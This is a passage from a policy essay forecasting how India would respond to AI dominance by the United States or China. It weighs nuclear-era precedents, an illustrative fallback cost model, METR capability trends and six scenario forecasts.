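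Predictions of how India would respond to an AI cut-off will be too optimistic if they are based on its famous successes. India built the PARAM supercomputer in three years from parts it could buy, but even a successful rocket stage took two decades because it required new skills in metals, pumps and extreme cold. Building an AI application on a downloaded model resembles the PARAM project, while building a frontier model without American chips would be closer to the rocket stage, and probably harder.

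India also has less time to catch up in AI than it had in rocketry. The Russian rocket engine it copied dated from the Soviet Moon programme of the 1960s, and the design was still useful when the Indian version flew in 2014. If an Indian laboratory took twenty years, or even three, to match Mythos 5, foreign companies would long since have built better models.

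## Resistance or accommodation under different forms of AI dominance

India's nuclear strategy depended on conditions particular to nuclear weapons, and some of them do not come close to holding for AI, which improves every few months. India refused to sign the NPT, built nuclear weapons anyway, and in 2008 won an exception from the countries that had excluded it from nuclear trade. The equivalent strategy for AI would be to reject a dominant AI state's terms, develop its own models and negotiate later from a stronger position.

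### The argument from the NPT

For the argument to work, four things that were roughly true of the bomb must also be true of AI:

1. India can build the technology itself.
2. A modest version of it is enough.
3. India can afford to take its time.
4. Refusing terms now leaves India able to bargain later.

India needed a Canadian reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear device, but Canada could not take the plutonium back. An AI programme stays dependent on foreign suppliers for longer, because India has to keep buying new chips abroad. Money is another obstacle. *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026), from the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, estimates that India might put about $20 billion of public and private money into AI over roughly five years, compared with about $350 billion for China and $1,000 billion for the United States. India's figure overstates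 its AI spending, because more than half of it is a fund that also covers quantum computing and other new technologies.

The same paper cites Fathom-R1, a small reasoning model from Mumbai, as a sign of untapped talent and says it beat OpenAI and DeepSeek models at contest mathematics. Fractal made it by further training a model that DeepSeek had released. Indian developers can build good models on top of other developers' work, and Sarvam has trained useful ones from scratch, but India's current budget and chip supply are too small to train a frontier model.

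Whether a modest version is enough depends on the use. A state with a small nuclear arsenal can deter one with a large arsenal, because the attacker has to worry about the few bombs that would get through, but most AI does not work by deterrence. A model that explains crop insurance in Bhojpuri is useful however good the best American model is. But in cybersecurity, an attacker with a stronger model can find flaws that the defender's model misses, and the government roughly estimates that CERT-In's substitutes for Mythos could handle only about two-thirds of the work. A modest model would therefore serve most public services well but leave India exposed in security, where it would worry most about a dominant state's lead.

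The case for taking time is much weaker. India spread its nuclear tests over 24 years, but a fission bomb designed in the 1970s still works, so the delay did little harm to the quality of its weapons. In AI, delay would be the main disadvantage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would double about 13 times during a four-year effort to catch up, growing roughly ten-thousandfold.

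The ten-thousandfold figure should not be read literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such trends overstate what AI can do in real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts the extrapolated horizons at 33 times the one OpenAI found in its own research and 41 times Google's, and he finds that the gap is growing. The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent,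 although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Waiting would leave India far behind even on a much slower trend. If the length of tasks that the best models can manage doubled every eight months, a model four years behind would manage tasks only a sixty-fourth as long. A short lag does much less damage, since even at METR's faster pace a model six months behind handles tasks a little under a third as long. A copy of a recent open-weight model is therefore a better fallback than an Indian imitation of today's best model that arrives in 2030.

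Bargaining later would also be harder. The plutonium that India kept away from inspectors was about as useful in 2008 as when India made it, but a model or a stock of GPUs would lose most of its bargaining value within a few years. India would still have a large market and a border with China, and its usefulness against China won it the nuclear exception. American officials might care less about that usefulness if AI gave the United States a decisive lead, or if they were getting on well with Beijing. Refusal would also do India more harm in the meantime. The nuclear embargo mainly hurt the power programme and a few advanced industries, whereas doing without the best AI would affect banks, hospitals and software exporters at once.

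At a technology summit in New Delhi on 3 December 2026, Jaishankar argued that governments and a few institutions had controlled nuclear and space technology, whereas today's technology is commercial, widely available and often open-source. There was "no Alamogordo moment", he said, referring to the first nuclear test, according to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics*. If he is right, AI dominance looks unlikely, because no state can control the technology tightly enough to impose an AI version of the NPT. The spread of open-weight models supports him. But in June a single American order took two of the strongest models offline worldwide, so control of frontier models is tighter than his contrast suggests.

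India's nuclear record still helps predict which texts it will refuse to sign, but it is a poor guide to how long the country could do without foreign AI.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Building an alternative and refusing foreign technology are separate decisions, and a simple model helps to show why. It is illustrative only, with made-up numbers. Let p be the chance of a cut-off over some period and L the loss India would suffer if it had no alternative. Let f be the share of that loss that a domestic fallback would prevent, and C the cost of the fallback. Without a fallback, India's expected loss is p × L. With one, India expects to lose p × L × (1 − f) and also pays C. Building is therefore worthwhile when

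p × L × f > C

Suppose L is 100, f is 0.6 and C is 8. If the chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent, the fallback saves 3 on average and costs 8, so India should not build it. At 20 per cent, it saves 12 on average and is worth building. The break-even chance is about 13 per cent.

Suppose access to foreign AI is worth 30 to India. India can accept it and risk being cut off, or refuse it and give up the benefit to avoid that risk.

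| Chance of a cut-off | Accept access, no fallback | Accept access and build a fallback | Refuse access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| 40% | −10 | 6 | 0 |
| 60% | −30 | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of a cut-off is 20 per cent, India does best by accepting access and building its own models as well. With those models as a fallback, India should refuse access only if the chance of a cut-off passes 55 per cent, rather than 30 per cent. Government spending on Indian models is therefore weak evidence that India means to resist, and it could make India more willing to accommodate.

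Jaishankar's conduct fits this combination. Hindustan Times' *Chips, AI, and factories* (2026) reports that in November he called self-reliance programmes "the building blocks of a foreign policy". Within three weeks he discussed trusted partnerships with Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, in New Delhi, according to Hindustan Times' *Jaishankar meets Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar in Delhi; discusses trusted tech partnerships* (2026).

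The real values are much harder to estimate. The loss depends on how long the cut-off lasts and how heavily India relies on the service. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, and a bank that had only been trying it out lost almost nothing. The share of the loss that the fallback would prevent, f, also shrinks as foreign models improve. If f fell to 0.3, the break-even chance would double to about 27 per cent.

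The model's terms may also affect one another. An American government angry enough to withhold AI models might also withhold chips, just when the fallback needed new ones. Building the fallback could even make a cut-off more likely if Washington saw Indian subsidies as unfair trade, as it described some of them in November. But the model also leaves out the everyday value of Indian AI, such as better service in Indian languages, which would justify some of the spending even without a cut-off.

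### Agency, sovereignty or alignment

The main positions in the Indian debate rest on different judgements about these terms. Advocates of full sovereignty, such as Major General Dilawar Singh, want to raise f, the share of the loss prevented, by building as much as possible at home. If a complete set of Indian technologies cost 40 and prevented 90 per cent of a loss of 100, it would be worth building only if the chance of a cut-off was above 44 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is optimistic for a country that cannot make the chips.

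Waslekar and colleagues ask for less. They would at least double India's pool of 38,000 GPUs by 2028 and use the size of the Indian market to extract reciprocity and compliance from foreign AI companies. They put the United States at 850,000 H100-standard chips in late 2025 and China at 110,000. Twice India's present pool would be less than a tenth of the American figure, and many of India's chips are weaker than an H100. They would also require national security impact reports for all AI models, including imported ones. This would cost far less than doubling the GPU pool, and the government could use the reports to identify services that could not survive a cut-off.

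The columnist Rajeev Srinivasan's proposal in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (2026) is the closest to the policy that follows from the model. He wants India to own enough of each layer, without owning everything, to prevent any single decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley from switching off an Indian hospital, farm advisory service or court system. He also wants at least two credible Indian AI models and tested fallback systems for critical services by 2030. Testing is the most valuable part, because nobody knows how much of the loss an untested fallback would prevent. India cannot meet his standard for AI chips, though a reserve of spare machines would delay the effects of a cutoff.

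Those who favour closer alignment with Washington hope it will reduce p, the chance of a cut-off. Malik would give the United States trade concessions to protect cooperation on AI and chips, and Tellis wants preferential ties in all areas. In the model, reducing the chance of a cut-off from 20 to 10 per cent is worth 10 to a country with no fallback, while building the fallback is worth only 4. Alignment would therefore be the better investment if it worked and the concessions were small. There is little evidence that it works, since the June order exempted no ally and the chip rule of January 2025 exempted only some.

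Nirupama Rao's position combines parts of both. She wants India to aim for "strategic agency". IANS quotes her defining this as the ability to "shape options, influence standards and make choices that others must take seriously". She considers full autonomy an illusion in a technology with so many interconnected parts, but she also rejects the idea that access to world markets makes domestic capability unnecessary. She proposes more research and manufacturing at home, investment in energy and computing, and a wide range of partners, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, the Nordic countries, Singapore and the Gulf states.

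Rao is probably right to reject both extremes, since India can neither replace its main suppliers nor count on any of them. But her approach requires leverage, and India has little to withhold that would hurt Washington quickly. Most of her proposed partners depend on American chips too. Influence over standards looks more attainable, starting with Pax Silica's lists of sensitive technologies.

### Doctrine, China or domestic politics

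Any forecast of how India will act depends on what has driven its conduct so far. If Indian governments followed strategic autonomy as a doctrine, they would refuse an inferior legal status regardless of who proposed it or the consequences of refusing. If fear of China drove them, they would accept American terms when China looked dangerous, except those that left India exposed. If domestic politics drove them, they would reject whatever voters found humiliating and quietly concede the rest.

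India's refusal to sign the NPT doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict it. The treaty gave India a lower rank, gave China the higher one, and would have been very hard for any Indian government to defend. A demand that both India and China give up training frontier models would be a better test. A government following doctrine would refuse, while one mainly afraid of China would be tempted to accept because the demand would also limit its strongest rival.

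Fear of China explains much of India's choice of partners. India turned to the United States in 1962, to the Soviet Union in 1971 when it feared Chinese intervention, and to the United States again after the Ladakh clash of 2020. But this fear doesn't explain very well why Modi responded to American tariffs in 2025 partly by repairing relations with Beijing, and it doesn't explain why India kept buying oil from Russia, which now depends heavily on China.

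Domestic politics is better at explaining the terms on which India cooperates. The nuclear agreement nearly brought down a government in 2008, and the trade statement of February 2026 left the most sensitive farm goods unnamed. But Indian politicians do not always reward resistance. The opposition criticised the government both when India was missing from Pax Silica and when Washington "permitted" it to buy Russian oil. A government can be embarrassed by being left out as well as by giving in, so it has good reason to join a group and negotiate the wording.

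The doctrine of strategic autonomy is a weaker guide to what India will do about AI than the threat from China or what a government can defend in Parliament, because ministers have used the phrase to cover very different policies. The firmest prediction it supports is that India will not sign away its legal equality, and domestic politics supports the same prediction.

### Forecasts for six cases

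Each forecast assumes that its case has arisen and covers the following two years. The confidence levels are judgements based on India's record, not outputs of the illustrative model.

| Case | India's likely conduct | Confidence | What would refute the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead, open sale | Accommodation: buys freely and funds modest models of its own | 90% | India bars American frontier models from ordinary commercial use |
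| American lead, licensed access | Hedging: applies for licences, accepts security conditions and keeps other models in use | 80% | India rejects licences on principle, or drops Chinese open-weight models to get them |
| Demand that others renounce frontier training | Resistance in law: refuses a binding promise but starts no crash programme | 75% | India signs a treaty that lets others train models that it may not |
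| Joint US-Chinese limits | Hedging: stays out of a binding two-class agreement, asks for a seat and mostly keeps within the limits | 65% | India signs without a change in its rank, or deliberately exceeds the limits |
| Chinese lead | Resistance to China and closer ties with the United States, without an alliance | 80% | Indian government agencies come to rely on AI services run from China |
| A lead so large that refusal changes nothing | Accommodation, in wording that India can defend at home | 65% | India forgoes the technology for a year or more at obvious cost |

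### An American lead

While American companies sell their models openly, as they broadly did in December 2026 apart from restricted models such as Mythos 5, India has little reason to resist American dominance. Indian companies buy what works, and a government that sees little risk of losing access will find it hard to justify an expensive alternative. A trade quarrel might change this, but India did not retaliate even against the American tariffs of 2025, and it banned Chinese apps in 2020 only after Indian soldiers had died.

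Licensing would be harder to accept because American officials would decide which Indians could use a model and for what purpose. But India has already accepted a small version of this to get access to Mythos, and its signing of the San Francisco Declaration also suggests that it leans toward accommodation.

India would probably bargain over the text of a licensing agreement, as it did over its military agreements with the United States. It might object to American inspectors in Indian data centres, or to checks on the nationality of Indian companies' foreign staff. India is most likely to refuse an agreement if it demands exclusivity. A licence that required Indian cloud companies to remove Chinese open-weight models would deprive India of its best fallback in return for access that Washington could still withdraw. But the United Arab Emirates gave way under similar pressure, so India's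 refusal is far from certain.

A demand that other countries renounce frontier training would most resemble the NPT. India might refuse even though it trains no frontier models and would give up nothing it has now. In 1968 it refused to renounce nuclear weapons that Haksar thought it did not need. India would most likely offer instead a voluntary moratorium that it could end, like its moratorium on nuclear testing.

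The main reason to doubt the forecast is that India's response could depend on the details. A limit set at a hundred times the computing power Sarvam used would not affect Indian laboratories for years, whereas a limit near Sarvam's level would outlaw projects the government is already funding. The dominant state could also offer guaranteed access in return, which India badly wants, and India has accepted unequal terms before when membership was valuable enough.

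A safety argument might win over some Indian strategists, though perhaps not in the form Washington would want. Pankaj Saran, the former ambassador who runs NatStrat, mentions the campaign to ban superintelligence in his foreword to the paper by Waslekar and colleagues. He concludes that India can "legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders". That is a demand for restraint by the leading countries, much like India's old complaint about the growth of existing nuclear arsenals.

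### Limits agreed by Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at two meetings in autumn 2026 but agreed on little that would limit anyone. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). When the summit ended on 25 September, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

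On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the talks so far were technical and still "a work in progress", with nothing to announce (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

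Indian commentators worried more about friendlier US-China relations than about the AI talks. In *US-China Thaw*, the columnist K. C. Singh (2026) noted that Trump had called his previous summit with Xi a "G-2" encounter, implying that the US and China were the two premier powers. The article's headline describes India as "frozen out". The Business Standard opinion article *The G2 illusion* (2026) argued that India must strengthen its strategic autonomy while Washington and Beijing make deals with each other.

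Jaishankar was more guarded. During the week of the Washington summit, he told a meeting of developing countries that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). He also called for using AI's opportunities while preparing for its consequences (IANS, *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks*, 2026). The nearest thing to an official reaction came on 4 October, when he said other countries want US-Chinese relations to be neither "too hot" nor "too good" (Open Magazine, *Jaishankar's 'Goldilocks' Pitch*). He meant the relationship in general, but the remark also describes India's interest in the AI talks.

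India would gain from limits that slowed only the two leading countries. If the time horizon doubled once a year, a four-year effort to catch up would span four doublings instead of 13. Limits that held every country at its current level would keep India well behind China. As with the NPT, whose drafting the United States and the Soviet Union led together, India would probably stay out of such an agreement without obstructing it, while asking for a United Nations process in which it had a vote.

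This forecast deserves less confidence than the others about formal rules. India would benefit greatly from an agreement that reliably restrained Chinese AI, and its government might accept a lower rank to get one. India might also join if it had even a minor role in drafting the agreement.

### A Chinese lead

If China took the lead, India would have stronger reasons to resist than it has with the United States. The two countries have a disputed border, and India already restricts Chinese companies and apps. India would still use Chinese technology where it safely could. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. India's treatment of DeepSeek in 2025 suggests that it would run Chinese models on Indian machines but avoid services hosted in China.

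If China stopped releasing its best models, India would turn to the United States for chips and joint research, and would have its strongest reason yet to spend heavily on its own AI. It would probably not sign a mutual defence pact, since it did not sign one even after China defeated it in 1962.

Business pressure is the main reason this forecast could be wrong. If the best AI were available only from servers in China, Indian exporters would ask for an exception like the one electronics factories won for Chinese technicians, and the ban on government use might become hard to maintain.

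### A lead that refusal cannot affect

A state might get so far ahead that India's refusal would neither slow it down nor protect India. It would have little need for India's market, engineers or signature. AI that does AI research could produce such a lead, because the country with the best models would also improve them fastest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

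The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about how to interpret what they saw. Faster progress at one company also does not guarantee a lasting national lead. Chinese developers were still only months behind at the end of 2026.

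India has never faced a state with a lead of this kind. The closest precedent is its dependence on American wheat in the 1960s, when it gave way to American pressure on farm policy but not on the Vietnam War. It would probably give way again on the substance and bargain over the form, asking for data centres under Indian law, an agreement written for India and perhaps an exemption for its armed forces. Refusing outright would mean worse medicine, a weaker software industry and a less secure border, and the dominant state would have no reason to offer better terms.

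Nuclear weapons are the main reason for doubt. India would be very unlikely to accept foreign control over them, and a dominant AI state would still have to take them seriously unless AI allowed it to find and destroy them before India could use them. The weapons might protect India from an invasion or an ultimatum, but India could not use them to force anyone to sell it an AI model.

If such a lead is coming, India would do better to bargain before it arrives. Waiting improved India's terms in the nuclear case, but a growing AI lead would worsen them. India could more easily win advance notice of a cut-off, or a grace period for existing customers, while American companies still want its business and American officials still want its help.
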